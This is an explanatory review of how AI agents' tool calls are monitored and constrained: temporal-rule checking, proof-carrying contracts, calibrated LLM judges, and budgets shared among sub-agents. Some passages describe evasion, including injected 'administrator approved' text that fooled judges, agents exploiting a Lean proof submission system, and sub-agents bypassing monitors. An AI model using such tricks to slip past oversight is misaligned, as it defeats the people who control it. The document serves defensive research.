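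Missing arrows are more dangerous than extra ones, because when an arrow is missing, the engine can't derive the label and the email goes out. New events take a moment to reach the engine, so FORGE delays each decision until the engine has received every event that may have influenced the action. This wait would probably not protect a request budget, because two parallel calls that come from the same message don't influence each other, so neither would wait for the other.

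### Rules about order in time

In the dashcam run that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent used an estimate of the camera's motion before validating it, which broke a rule about the order of steps. To catch this, the monitor must check whether a required earlier step is missing.

The VIGIL system has a small rule language with six standard forms. One forbids an event outright, another requires one event to come before a second, and another requires a later response to an event. The validation rule uses the second of these forms. If a step uses an artifact *x*, an earlier step must have validated the same *x*. The format check in the dashcam run therefore could not count as validation of the motion estimate, because it examined the final output.

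A log is finite, so VIGIL can replace "every step" and "some earlier step" with explicit lists. The agent used the estimate, called M, at step 5. For that step the rule becomes:

*if step 5 uses M, then step 1 validates M, or step 2 does, or step 3 does, or step 4 does.*

VIGIL writes one such condition for each step. It gives these conditions and the facts from the log to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. In this run, step 5 used M and none of the first four steps validated it, so the condition for step 5 can't be true. The solver reports that the facts and conditions are *unsatisfiable*, which means the run breaks the rule.

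The solver also returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Here the core contains only the condition for step 5. VIGIL can therefore block that call and report to the principal which step was at fault.

Solvers can be slow on hard problems, but this one is easy. The log already determines whether each fact is true, so the solver doesn't have to search through possible values. An ordinary program could evaluate the conditions directly and reach the same verdict, so the solver's main benefit is the explanation it returns.

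This method treats any event missing from the log as one that did not happen. VIGIL therefore blocks a legitimate step if a validation is missing from the log, and fails to detect a violation if the use of an unvalidated artifact is missing.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the solver took an average of 0.27 seconds per trace. The whole process took 4.38 seconds, mostly because a language model had to translate a skill's documentation into rules. At that speed, running VIGIL's full process for each of the web test's 10,000 requests would add about 12 hours. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse. With the rules ready, the solver alone would add 45 minutes, and probably more because the trace keeps getting longer. A firm would still do better to keep simple limits in the five-clause test and use the solver for the few steps that have an ordering rule.

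Translation errors also make the exact check less useful. One skill had a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when translating it. The solver applied the mistranslated rule correctly, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

### A proof with every call

In FORGE and VIGIL, the monitor does the reasoning, so it must be able to evaluate every rule. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* moves the reasoning to the agent, and the Airlock only checks the proof that comes with each call.

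The Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove. It builds the statement from the contract's clauses and a model of the tool, which lists the states that the call might lead to. Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent to prove two things, for every situation that complies with the contract and is consistent with what the agent can see:

- The tool's model includes at least one possible outcome for this call.
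- Every outcome in the model satisfies the contract's clauses, including the intermediate states while the call is running.

Without the first requirement, the agent could make a call whose effects nobody had described. If the model listed no outcomes for some unusual call, "every outcome is safe" would be true automatically.

To enforce the travel contract's €2,000 limit, the Airlock records each booking's maximum charge, including fees, in a ledger before it requests authorisation from the payment provider. The hotel's final charge therefore can't push the total over the limit, provided the payment provider enforces that maximum. If the ledger already totals *b* euros and the new booking costs at most *q* euros, the budget part of the statement reduces to *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000.

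Suppose the agent books a first night for €900 and two more for €500 each:

- 0 + 900 = 900
- 900 + 500 = 1,400
- 1,400 + 500 = 1,900

The agent can prove that each of these payments is safe. If it then tries to add a €150 extra, the total would be €2,050. The statement that this payment is safe is false, so no proof exists, and the Airlock rejects the call and returns the reason to the agent.

A simpler rule, such as a cap of €600 per night, would also protect the budget, because three nights could cost at most €1,800. But it would reject the €900 night even though the whole trip costs only €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues use this example to show that fixed rules can block safe actions.

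The example doesn't really show why proofs are needed, though, because a monitor can check *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000 itself. This condition is the budget clause in the five-clause test, with the maximum charge as the cost. Proofs become useful when no program can decide the exact condition in every case. Any fixed rule that refuses all unsafe calls must then also refuse some safe ones, but an agent can still get a safe call through if it finds a proof for that call.

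The approach relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. For example, someone trying to prove that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers could divide it by each prime number in order, but would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Anyone given the proof "83 × 97 = 8,051" can check it with one multiplication.

Formal proofs work in a similar way. To find one, the agent must choose which known facts to use and in which order, and most choices lead nowhere. For a sufficiently rich language of clauses, no program can settle every statement. The finished proof records the choices that worked, so the checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules of logic without searching. Very long proofs still take longer to check, but the checker runs separately, and the Airlock can cancel it if the agent submits a new request.

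The agent can also get the proof from any source, including its own model, an automated prover or a stranger's suggestion, because a wrong proof fails the check. But the Airlock must write the statement itself. An agent that could change the notation might make the statement mean something trivial and then submit a valid proof of that. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where agents exploited a Lean submission system this way.

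A proof can also go out of date, as in the earlier example of two simultaneous requests. Suppose the ledger stands at €1,800, the limit is €2,000, and the agent prepares proofs for two bookings of €200. Each proof is correct when the agent prepares it, because 1,800 + 200 = 2,000. But the Airlock runs calls one after another, and it accepts a proof only if the agent based it on information published after the most recent call. The first booking therefore invalidates the second proof. To make the second booking, the agent would have to prove that 2,000 + 200 is at most 2,000, which is impossible. Each accepted proof also authorises only one call, so the agent can't reuse the first proof to book twice.

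Other things can change while the agent is working on a proof. For example, time passes and an email may arrive. The Airlock regularly runs a control step that takes a new reading and can end the contract if necessary. Each request specifies how many of these steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover every change that the model allows in that period. A longer period gives the agent more time to find a proof but makes the statement harder to prove.

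If the agent can't find a proof in time, the call doesn't run, even if it is safe. Proofs for routine payments should be easy to find, since Lean can handle simple arithmetic automatically. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future tests to measure how often agents find proofs for harder clauses and how long the search takes.

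## Questions that cannot be decided exactly

The five-clause test always gives an answer because it checks one event whose fields are already known. The security firm will also want to know whether a monitor can enforce a given rule at all, whether a new tool is safe to install, whether the rules contain a mistake, and whether an email contains personal data. Each of these questions is harder than checking a single event, for a different reason.

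### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Ray sharpens Schneider's result about safety properties for monitors that must decide before an irreversible effect. Take any rule that at least one trace satisfies. A monitor can be both sound and transparent for that rule exactly when two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- A program can recognise the rule's *good prefixes*, the traces so far that could still continue without breaking the rule.

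These conditions are enough. The monitor adds the proposed event to the realised trace and blocks the event if the result is not a good prefix. An agent that complies with the rule never proposes such an event, so the monitor never interferes with it.

The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment shows why an enforceable rule must be a safety property. One agent makes a payment and then reads emails forever, which breaks the rule. Another makes the same payment, reads a thousand emails and then sends the confirmation. A transparent monitor must allow every step the second agent takes. The two agents' traces are identical through the thousandth email, so the monitor must also allow the first agent's steps up to that point. The same holds for any number of emails, so the monitor can never intervene and the first agent's payment stays unconfirmed. Ray's proof applies this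 argument to every rule that is not a safety property. He also shows that replacing actions with different ones or deciding at random does not help the monitor.

The principal can often get most of what she wants from a stricter rule, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This is a safety property, and the monitor enforces it by blocking the second payment. At most one payment could then remain unconfirmed forever.

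Whether a monitor can recognise a property's good prefixes depends on the monitor's memory. A spending cap for each recipient requires a separate total for each, so a monitor with a fixed amount of memory can't enforce it for an unlimited number of recipients. For each kind of memory, Ray proves a version of the theorem stating that a monitor with that memory enforces exactly the safety properties whose good prefixes it can recognise.

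The theorem does not cover the earlier rule that the agent must report each finding within an hour, because Ray's model contains only events that the monitor can block, and the monitor cannot block the passing of time.

### Certifying a tool in advance

Agents sometimes download new tools while they work. Suppose the agent in the web test finds a scanner online. The contract forbids all access to local files, so before installing the scanner, the firm wants to certify that the scanner will never try to open a local file, whatever page it scans. David and colleagues show that no program can decide this correctly for every tool.

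The argument uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. If a program D could, someone could write a new program that applies D to the new program's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. The new program would run forever if D predicted that it would stop, and stop if D predicted that it would run forever, so D's prediction would be wrong in both cases.

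Now take any program M and any input *x*, and build a tool that works as follows:

1. It ignores the web page.
2. It runs M on *x*.
3. If M stops, it tries to write a local file.

This tool attempts a forbidden effect exactly when M stops on *x*. A certifier that worked for every tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such certifier can exist. The argument requires only that tools can run arbitrary programs and that the contract forbids at least one effect that a tool can attempt. Lean checks the logical step from the halting problem to certification, but David and colleagues construct the tool only in their text.

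Even a very short tool can be hard to certify. For example, a tool could check each even number from 4 upwards and write a file if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying that this tool never writes a file would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

A runtime monitor avoids the problem because it checks each effect when the tool attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the attempt will happen. If the Goldbach tool ever attempts to write its file, the monitor denies the write; until then, there is nothing to decide. This again requires complete mediation.

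The drawback is that the monitor detects the problem late. A scanner might send 9,000 requests and then fail because it can't save its results, wasting most of the firm's budget. Advance checks are therefore still useful, and the theorem allows them as long as their only mistakes are rejecting harmless tools. For example, a checker could reject every tool whose code contains a file operation. It would never approve a tool that opens a file, but it would also reject harmless tools whose file operations never run.

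A time limit on each run makes it decidable in principle whether the tool ever attempts a forbidden effect, since someone could try every input the tool can read within the limit. In practice, the inputs are web pages, and there are far too many to try. Even a tool that never attempts a forbidden effect might contact a host outside the scope or exceed the budget, so the firm would still need the monitor.

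### Checking the rules for mistakes

The firm also wants to find mistakes in its rules before the monitor enforces them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer into rules for tool calls. Simple checks against the tool descriptions found structural defects in 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer.

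One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent needed approval to look up a flight's status. A more capable model made fewer mistakes, but six of its 91 candidate rules still relied on an argument that the tool doesn't take.

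Ray studies the more basic question of whether a given set of rules can ever forbid anything. If it can't, someone has made a mistake. Whether a program can always answer this question depends on what kind of counting the rules can use.

If the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, such as the number of open connections and the number of unused approvals, and can test whether each is at zero, they can carry out any computation. One counter can store several numbers as the exponents of different primes. For example, 600 = 2³ × 3¹ × 5² stores the numbers 3, 1 and 2. To add one to the first of them, the rules double the counter to 1,200 = 2⁴ × 3¹ × 5², using the other counter as scratch space.

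Ray uses this to turn any program into a set of rules. The rules record which line the program has reached, and whenever the agent performs a particular action, the monitor executes that line and moves on to the next. The agent breaks the rules if its action brings the program to the line where it halts. The rules therefore forbid something exactly when the program halts, so a checker that could decide, for every set of rules, whether it forbids anything would solve the halting problem. The monitor can still enforce the rules because it executes only one line per action.

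Nobody would write such rules on purpose, but if a rule language allows these counters, its designers can't supply a checker that is right about every set of rules. Restricting the language to counters that only go up isn't enough if rules can compare two counters. A rule could count connections opened and connections closed, and the difference between the two counts would still go up and down.

Ray then describes a more limited language in which a checker always reaches an answer. Counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a rule about one recipient cannot depend on another recipient's total. The language can still express many useful rules, including a limit of €500 per recipient per day and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes the agent's access. A checker can handle these rules for the following reasons:

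- It needs to track a total only up to the limit. Once a recipient's total has passed €500, nothing can bring it back down, so the checker can treat all larger totals as the same. If payments are in whole euros, this leaves 502 cases: 0 to 500, and "more than 500".
- It needs to follow only one recipient. If some sequence of payments breaks the limit for Alice, deleting everyone else's payments leaves a sequence that still breaks it.
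- Revocation needs only a single yes-or-no value, which changes when the user revokes access.

The checker therefore has a finite number of cases to search, but the number can be enormous. Three separate limits of 10,000 give 10,002³ combinations, or about a trillion. Ray proves that the problem is in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The checker can search the combinations without storing them all at once, but in the worst case the search may take a very long time.

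The daily limit also shows how to reset a counter that only goes up. A trusted clock attaches the date to each payment, and the monitor starts a new counter for each recipient and date. A firm could limit the rate of requests in the same way, with a new counter for each minute. Counting by the minute avoids the 600,000 budgets that the eight-part contract would need for a week-long test, but it enforces a slightly weaker rule. With a limit of 100 per minute, an agent could send 100 requests just before the minute changes and another 100 just after.

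A rule can also pass all these checks and still be wrong. One of Yu and colleagues' rules had no structural defect but would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs where the agent completed its task. They found it by replaying recorded conversations, but replay can't show that the remaining rules are good.

### Rules about meaning

Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. One of its rules forbids sending personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A program can easily check the list, but nobody has a program that correctly decides whether any text contains personal data, so the monitor has to rely on a *judge*, a classifier that makes mistakes and is usually a language model. In Ray's experiments, the judge rates from 0 to 100 how likely an action is to break a policy, and the monitor blocks the action if the rating reaches a chosen threshold.

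The *miss rate* β is the share of violating actions that the monitor allows, and the *false-block rate* α is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for email screening. Adjusting the threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the share of legitimate emails it flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but raised the share of bad emails it missed from 6.2% to 12.5%.

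A better way of using the ratings can improve the trade-off only up to a point. Suppose a judge gives just three ratings, and tests with 100 violating and 100 compliant actions produce these invented results:

| Rating | Violating actions | Compliant actions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
| Medium | 25 | 15 |
| Low | 5 | 80 |

If the monitor blocks only high-rated actions, it misses 30% of violations and falsely blocks 5% of compliant actions. If it also blocks medium-rated actions, it misses 5% and falsely blocks 20%. If it blocks half of the medium-rated actions at random, it misses 17.5% and falsely blocks 12.5%.

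Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule is to start by blocking the ratings that are most common among violating actions relative to compliant ones. Here the ratios are 14 for high, about 1.7 for medium and about 0.06 for low. The lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate forms a curve, the *Neyman-Pearson frontier*. Ray points out that additional software can't get below this curve if it uses only the same information.

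More information can move the curve if the judge uses it. Ray wrote two versions of the context for each of 123 tool calls. In one, the instruction to make the call came from the user, and in the other, the same instruction came from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can't tell the versions apart. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and rated both versions the same in the other 108.

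### From one action to a whole session

A low miss rate can still add up to a high risk over many actions. If the agent attempts *H* violations and the judge misses each one with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^*H*.

With β = 0.01 and *H* = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If each of the 50 actions has a 10% chance of being a violation, the risk falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

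These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if the agent keeps attempting similar things. In the most extreme case, the judge makes the same decision about all 50 violations, so there is a 1% chance that all 50 get through, and otherwise none do. Without assuming independence, the chance that at least one gets through could be as high as 50 × 0.01 = 50%.

The formula also assumes that a blocked action doesn't change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a monitor. After a block, one stops, while the other may propose a new violation. The firm can't tell them apart using data from unmonitored runs, so it has to test the judge with the agent running.

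### Choosing a threshold by calibration

*Conformal calibration* is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. The firm collects *n* examples of violating actions and has the judge rate them. For a target of δ for a single action, it multiplies *n* + 1 by δ and rounds down to a whole number *k*. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest rating.

For example, with 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the monitor blocks everything that the judge rates at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its rating is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100 ratings. The monitor misses it only if its rating is among the five lowest, which has a probability of at most 5%. This holds however good or bad the judge is, but a poor judge leads to a low threshold, so the monitor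 blocks many harmless actions.

If *k* is zero, the method can't choose any rating as the threshold, and the monitor has to block everything. A target of 5% therefore requires at least 19 violations. To keep the risk for a session of 50 actions below 5%, the firm can divide the target by 50, but the resulting target of 0.1% per action requires at least 999 violations. Ray shows that the firm can avoid this division by calibrating on whole sessions. It would then need only 19 recorded sessions, but they would have to be representative of future sessions from beginning to end.

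This guarantee is an average over the sets of examples the firm might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a miss rate above the target. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the miss rate stays below the target with high probability over the choice of examples. It does this by searching for a better prompt for the judge instead of a better threshold.

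Buyers should also check which rate a certificate limits. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal calibration to agents that operate mobile apps, and limits the average share of actions that are both harmful and executed without review. This differs from the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the monitor allows. If one proposed action in 200 is harmful, a monitor that allows everything meets a target of 1% even though it misses every harmful action.

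A single rate can also hide a weakness in one part of a tool call, so *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each role a field can play. A firm could use this to set a stricter target for payment recipients than for message text. But each role then needs its own labelled examples, and roles with too few have to share a threshold.

### A study of 23 judges

Ray tested calibration on 23 judges, including open models, closed models and dedicated safety classifiers. The test items came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt-injection attacks on agents. They were 97 tasks a user might give an agent, which counted as compliant, and 35 goals an attacker might plant, which counted as violations. Ray split the items in half 500 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and measuring the errors on the other.

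At a risk target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have had the same result, because the method needs 19 violations and half of the data contains only 17 or 18.

At a target miss rate of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, missed 1.0% of violations and falsely blocked 78% of compliant items. The small sample probably also contributed to the false blocks. With 17 or 18 violations, *k* is 1, so the threshold is the lowest rating Gemma gave any violation in the sample. A single harmless-looking attack can therefore lower the threshold to where most compliant items are. At a target of 20%, Gemma missed 13.8% of violations, but with so small a sample the true rate could have been above 26%.

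The items were also short instructions, not tool calls with their context. An attacker's goal may look innocent without context showing that it came from a web page instead of the user. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% and falsely blocked only 3% of compliant calls at the 10% target, while a judge with 3 billion parameters falsely blocked 58%. The study does show that a judge can meet its risk target and still be useless, but these differences make the 78% a poor estimate of a judge's performance in a real monitor.

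Results on one kind of violation are also a poor guide to results on another. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks. It blocked about 10% of compliant items in each test.

### Why attackers break the certificate

The calibration argument assumes that future violations are *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that the order in which they all appear carries no information. This assumption can fail even without an attacker. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calibrated thresholds for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, then applied them to different datasets. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. These were difficult cases, because the model's error rate on the new data was already above the target before any filtering.

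An attacker can make the assumption fail on purpose by waiting until the firm has fixed its threshold and then looking for violations that the judge rates as harmless. Ray tried a simple version of this by adding to each of the 35 AgentDojo violations a short sentence claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 50 out of 100, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, were inconclusive.

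Ray also derives a bound on the damage. If an attacker can add at most η to the miss rate for a single action, and the firm has calibrated for a session risk of δ over *H* actions, the risk under attack is at most δ + *H*η. With δ = 5%, *H* = 50 and η = 1 percentage point, the bound is 55%. With η = 20 points, the smallest of the eight clear increases, the bound reaches 100% after five actions and no longer guarantees anything.

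If the firm knew η, it could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target of δ/*H* − η per action. For a 5% risk over 50 actions, this works only if η is below 0.1 percentage points. The firm would also have to prove that no attacker can exceed η. Testing can't prove this, because each test shows only what one wording achieves.

The added sentence has no effect on spending caps or on the ban on sending after revocation, because these rules don't use the judge's rating and the sentence changes neither the recipient nor the amount. The firm could also protect personal data without the judge's rating by forbidding all emails to people not on the approved list. That rule would block some harmless emails, but an attacker could not get around it by rewording the message.

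## Combining contracts and dividing authority among agents

A real web test usually involves more than one contract or agent. The security firm may have a house policy for all its tests, in addition to the client's letter. The main agent may hand part of the work to sub-agents, each with its own contract. The firm then has to know whether the agents' combined actions stay within the client's limits.

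### When one contract is stricter than another

Suppose the firm gives an agent a contract that covers only api.example.com and allows 6,000 requests. An agent that complies with this contract should also comply with the client's, which covers every subdomain and allows 10,000. David and colleagues define *refinement* to make this exact. A contract *C*′ refines *C* if it meets seven conditions:

1. Scope: *C* admits every target that *C*′ admits.
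2. Allowed effects: *C* allows every effect that *C*′ allows.
3. Forbidden effects: *C*′ forbids everything that *C* forbids.
4. Budgets: *B*′(*r*) ≤ *B*(*r*) for every resource *r*.
5. Disclosure: *C* permits every pair of data kind and destination that *C*′ permits.
6. Tracked resources: *C*′ tracks every resource that *C* tracks.
7. Accounting: both contracts use the same cost function and the same flow function.

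They prove that if *C*′ refines *C*, every trace that satisfies *C*′ also satisfies *C*. The firm can therefore compare the two contracts once instead of examining traces. A contract that uses the same accounting and forbids everything also refines the client's, so refinement doesn't show that a contract is useful.

The proof takes one event at a time. Most clauses are immediate, since a target inside the narrower scope is also inside the wider one. The budget clause needs three of the conditions. *C* tracks requests, so *C*′ must track them too, and at each event the monitor for *C*′ has checked that

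cost of this event + cost of all earlier events ≤ *B*′(requests) ≤ *B*(requests).

The left side is the total under *C*′. It is also the total under *C*, but only because both contracts use the same counting rule.

Suppose the stricter contract did not count HEAD requests, because they fetch only headers. The agent could send 6,000 GET requests and 5,000 HEAD requests. The stricter contract would count 6,000 requests and the client's would count 11,000, so the trace could satisfy the stricter contract but violate the client's, even though the client's budget is larger. A difference in the flow functions would cause a similar problem, because a contract that labels no data never denies a disclosure.

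The proof would also work if equality were replaced by the weaker condition that *C*′ never charges less than *C* and never declares fewer flows. A contract that charges two units for each request could then still count as stricter.

### Combining two contracts

If the firm wants one monitor to enforce both the client's letter and its own house policy, it can *compose* them. David and colleagues' operation keeps only what both contracts permit, forbids what either forbids, and takes the smaller budget:

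| Part | Client's letter | House policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | *.example.com | hosts of all current clients | *.example.com |
| Allowed methods | GET, HEAD | GET, HEAD, POST | GET, HEAD |
| Forbidden | files, programs | requests to payments.example.com | files, programs, requests to payments.example.com |
| Request budget | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Reports may go to | dashboard | dashboard, firm's archive | dashboard |

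The operation that combines two contracts copies the list of tracked resources, the cost function and the flow function from the first. Two contracts are *compatible* if all three are the same in both. David and colleagues prove that any trace that satisfies the combination of two compatible contracts also satisfies each contract.

Combining incompatible contracts can drop a limit. Suppose the house policy tracks bytes instead of requests, with a limit of 50 million. The combined contract copies the client's list, which contains only requests, so the monitor never checks the byte limit. An agent could make 100 requests of one million bytes each, which uses 1% of the request budget and twice the byte budget. Composing the contracts in the opposite order would keep the byte limit and lose the request limit. To fix this, both contracts must track both resources and count them identically. The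 client's letter has no byte limit, so it would get a byte budget too large to restrict the agent.

David and colleagues expressly do not claim the converse, that a trace satisfying both contracts also satisfies their combination. For compatible contracts it does follow from their definitions. The derivation below is not theirs, and no proof assistant has checked it. Take any event in a trace that satisfies both contracts:

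- Scope: both scopes admit the target, so their intersection does too.
- Allowed: both contracts allow the effect, so it is in the intersection of the allowed effects.
- Not forbidden: neither contract forbids the effect, so it is not in the union of the forbidden effects.
- Budget: both contracts compute the same total for each tracked resource. That total is at most *B*₁(*r*) and at most *B*₂(*r*), so it is at most the smaller of the two.
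- Disclosure: both contracts declare the same flows and both permit them, so the combined rule permits them as well.

The combined contract therefore accepts exactly the traces that both contracts accept.

### Two sub-agents with 6,000 requests each

Suppose the main agent has a budget of 10,000 requests and starts two sub-agents, one to test the API and one to test the login pages. Each sub-agent has its own monitor and a budget of 6,000 requests. Each sub-contract refines the client's contract, but together the sub-agents can send 12,000 requests.

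This doesn't contradict the refinement theorem, which is about a single trace. Each sub-agent's trace satisfies the client's contract, but the client's servers receive the two traces merged into one. Four of the five clauses still hold for the merged trace because they apply to each event separately. For example, if neither sub-agent leaves the scope, the merged trace doesn't either. The budget clause applies to the total across events, so the merged trace can exceed the budget even if each sub-agent stays within it. A main agent can therefore give the same permissions to any number of sub-agents, but it has to divide its budget among them.

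A rule that compares each sub-agent only with its parent misses the problem. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), limits on quantities such as computing cost can only decrease along a chain of delegation. By itself, that rule would accept two budgets of 6,000, because both are below 10,000. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, start from a similar rule and point out that several sub-agents could each receive the same remaining budget. They add the requirement that

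budget the parent keeps + budgets of all its sub-agents ≤ parent's remaining budget.

As with parallel requests, the runtime must reserve each share in one indivisible step.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly from public GitHub issues. It attributes 11 incidents to sub-agents racing for the same budget, although two raters agreed only moderately on what caused each incident. In a test of this pattern, sub-agents that shared a counter without proper locking overspent in all 30 runs. Three more careful designs, including a properly locked counter, never overspent. Khan also wrote a library for the Rust programming language that catches the mistake earlier, because a program that tries to use a budget after giving it away doesn't compile.

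#### One shared trace

The firm can send every sub-agent's requests to one monitor, which enforces the client's contract on the merged trace. The soundness theorem covers that trace, so the total can't exceed 10,000 requests. The sub-agents also share the budget, so if the API test takes 2,000 requests and the login test takes 7,000, both finish.

The firm can still limit each sub-agent. The contract's author can define a resource called "requests by the API agent", similar to the earlier one for out-of-hours requests, and give it a budget of 6,000. Restricting one sub-agent to certain hosts is more awkward, because the scope and effect rules don't use the agent's identity. The author would need to define a resource that counts that agent's requests to any other host and give it a budget of zero.

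Because every request depends on the same total, a sub-agent in another data centre has to wait if it loses its connection to the monitor. Giving each data centre a copy of the total isn't safe. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two disconnected copies that both show one unit remaining. Each allows a request and subtracts one. When the connection returns, the copies agree on a balance of zero, which looks correct even though the agents have spent two units. Zhu and Wang prove that sub-agents can safely keep spending while disconnected only if each already has a share that nobody else can use.

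#### Shares that add up to the parent's budget

The main agent could keep 1,000 requests and give each of its two sub-agents 4,500. Each monitor then has to track only its own count, and the total can't exceed 1,000 + 4,500 + 4,500 = 10,000.

This also works when sub-agents start their own helpers. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction, starting with the agents that have no helpers, each of which stays within its own budget. Any other agent must fit its own requests and its helpers' budgets within its budget, so its whole branch stays within that amount. If the login agent keeps 500 requests and gives two helpers 2,000 each, the three can send at most 4,500 in total.

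Fixed shares can waste budget. If the API test again needs 2,000 requests and the login test 7,000, the login agent has to stop at 4,500 while 2,500 of the API agent's requests go unused. Ye and Tan reduce this waste by holding back 10–15% as a reserve and returning unused budget to a shared pool. They report no violations of their conservation law in 50 trials, but they tested it on the sum of the allocated shares. One of these trials included the agent that overran its own token budget, a problem request budgets don't have.

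Taking back a sub-agent's unused budget is risky if the sub-agent might still be running. Suppose the main agent loses contact with the API agent after 2,000 requests, assumes it has crashed, and gives the API agent's remaining 2,500 requests to the login agent. If the API agent's monitor is still working, it will also let the API agent send those 2,500 requests. The three agents could then send 1,000 + 4,500 + 7,000 = 12,500 requests.

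A slow sub-agent and a crashed one can look the same from outside, so waiting longer before reassigning the budget doesn't solve this. Zhu and Wang number the successive owners of each share. Before a new owner can spend it, the gateway that carries out the requests must stop accepting new requests under the old number. Any request with an unknown outcome stays charged until the gateway supplies proof of what happened. If the proof never arrives, the units are lost, but nobody can spend them twice. Zhu and Wang prove this under assumptions that include complete mediation. They tested the protocol by exploring small models and crashing a two-process system, but did not test it in production.

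For a web test on one reliable network, a shared trace is simpler and wastes less than separate shares, which make sense when sub-agents must keep working without a connection to a central monitor.

### Two monitors in series

Sometimes two monitors check the same request one after the other. Suppose the firm's monitor enforces the client's letter, and the client's own gateway refuses all requests to payments.example.com. Each monitor keeps its own trace. David and colleagues don't analyse this arrangement, but their definitions determine what happens.

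The agent first proposes 3,000 requests to payments.example.com. The firm's monitor allows them because they are in scope, and adds 3,000 to its count. The gateway then denies them all. Next, the agent proposes 10,000 requests to other hosts. The firm's monitor allows 7,000 and denies the rest because its count has reached the limit of 10,000. The client's servers have received only 7,000 requests, so the client misses out on 3,000 test requests. A single monitor with the combined contract would have denied the first 3,000 requests without counting them, and allowed all 10,000 that followed.

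The separate histories can't cause overspending. Every request that reaches the servers is in both traces, and costs are never negative, so each monitor's total is at least as high as the true total.

The arrangement still counts as transparent because, if the agent proposes only requests that comply with both contracts, neither monitor denies anything and the two traces stay identical. The traces diverge only after a denial, and transparency guarantees nothing about what follows. An attacker could exploit this with a page that tells the agent to contact payments.example.com repeatedly, which would use up the test's budget even though no request got through.

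In this example, putting the gateway's check first would help, because the firm's monitor would then charge only for requests that the gateway had accepted. If both monitors have budgets, though, whichever comes first can charge for requests that the other denies. A more general solution is for the later monitor to report its denials, so that the earlier one can remove those requests from its trace and refund their charges. This is safe, unlike a refund after a lost connection, because a denied request never reached the server.

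One advantage of running two monitors in series rather than combining their contracts is that the contracts don't have to be compatible. Each monitor does its own accounting, so one can limit requests and the other bytes.

### When the system changes during a task

The agent in the web test might install a scanner, start a sub-agent or switch to another language model. David and colleagues treat each change as a function that turns one configuration of the system into another. Their *adaptation theorem* states that, after any finite number of changes, every trace the system can produce satisfies the contract, provided that:

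- the initial configuration is safe;
- every change turns a safe configuration into a safe configuration;
- every trace that a safe configuration can produce satisfies the contract.

The proof is short. If the system starts safe and no change makes it unsafe, it is still safe at the end, so its traces satisfy the contract. This result depends mainly on the link from a safe configuration to compliant traces, which the theorem assumes. David and colleagues describe this part of their paper as "assumption plumbing", not a guarantee in its own right.

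They also give a more concrete version in which a configuration is safe if the monitor mediates every effect. In this version, the link follows from the soundness theorem. But the model represents mediation only as a yes-or-no flag, so the firm must ensure that each change preserves mediation in the real system. For example, it could install the scanner in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the monitor. If it started a sub-agent on a rented server with its own internet connection, the sub-agent could bypass the monitor, and the theorem would no longer apply.

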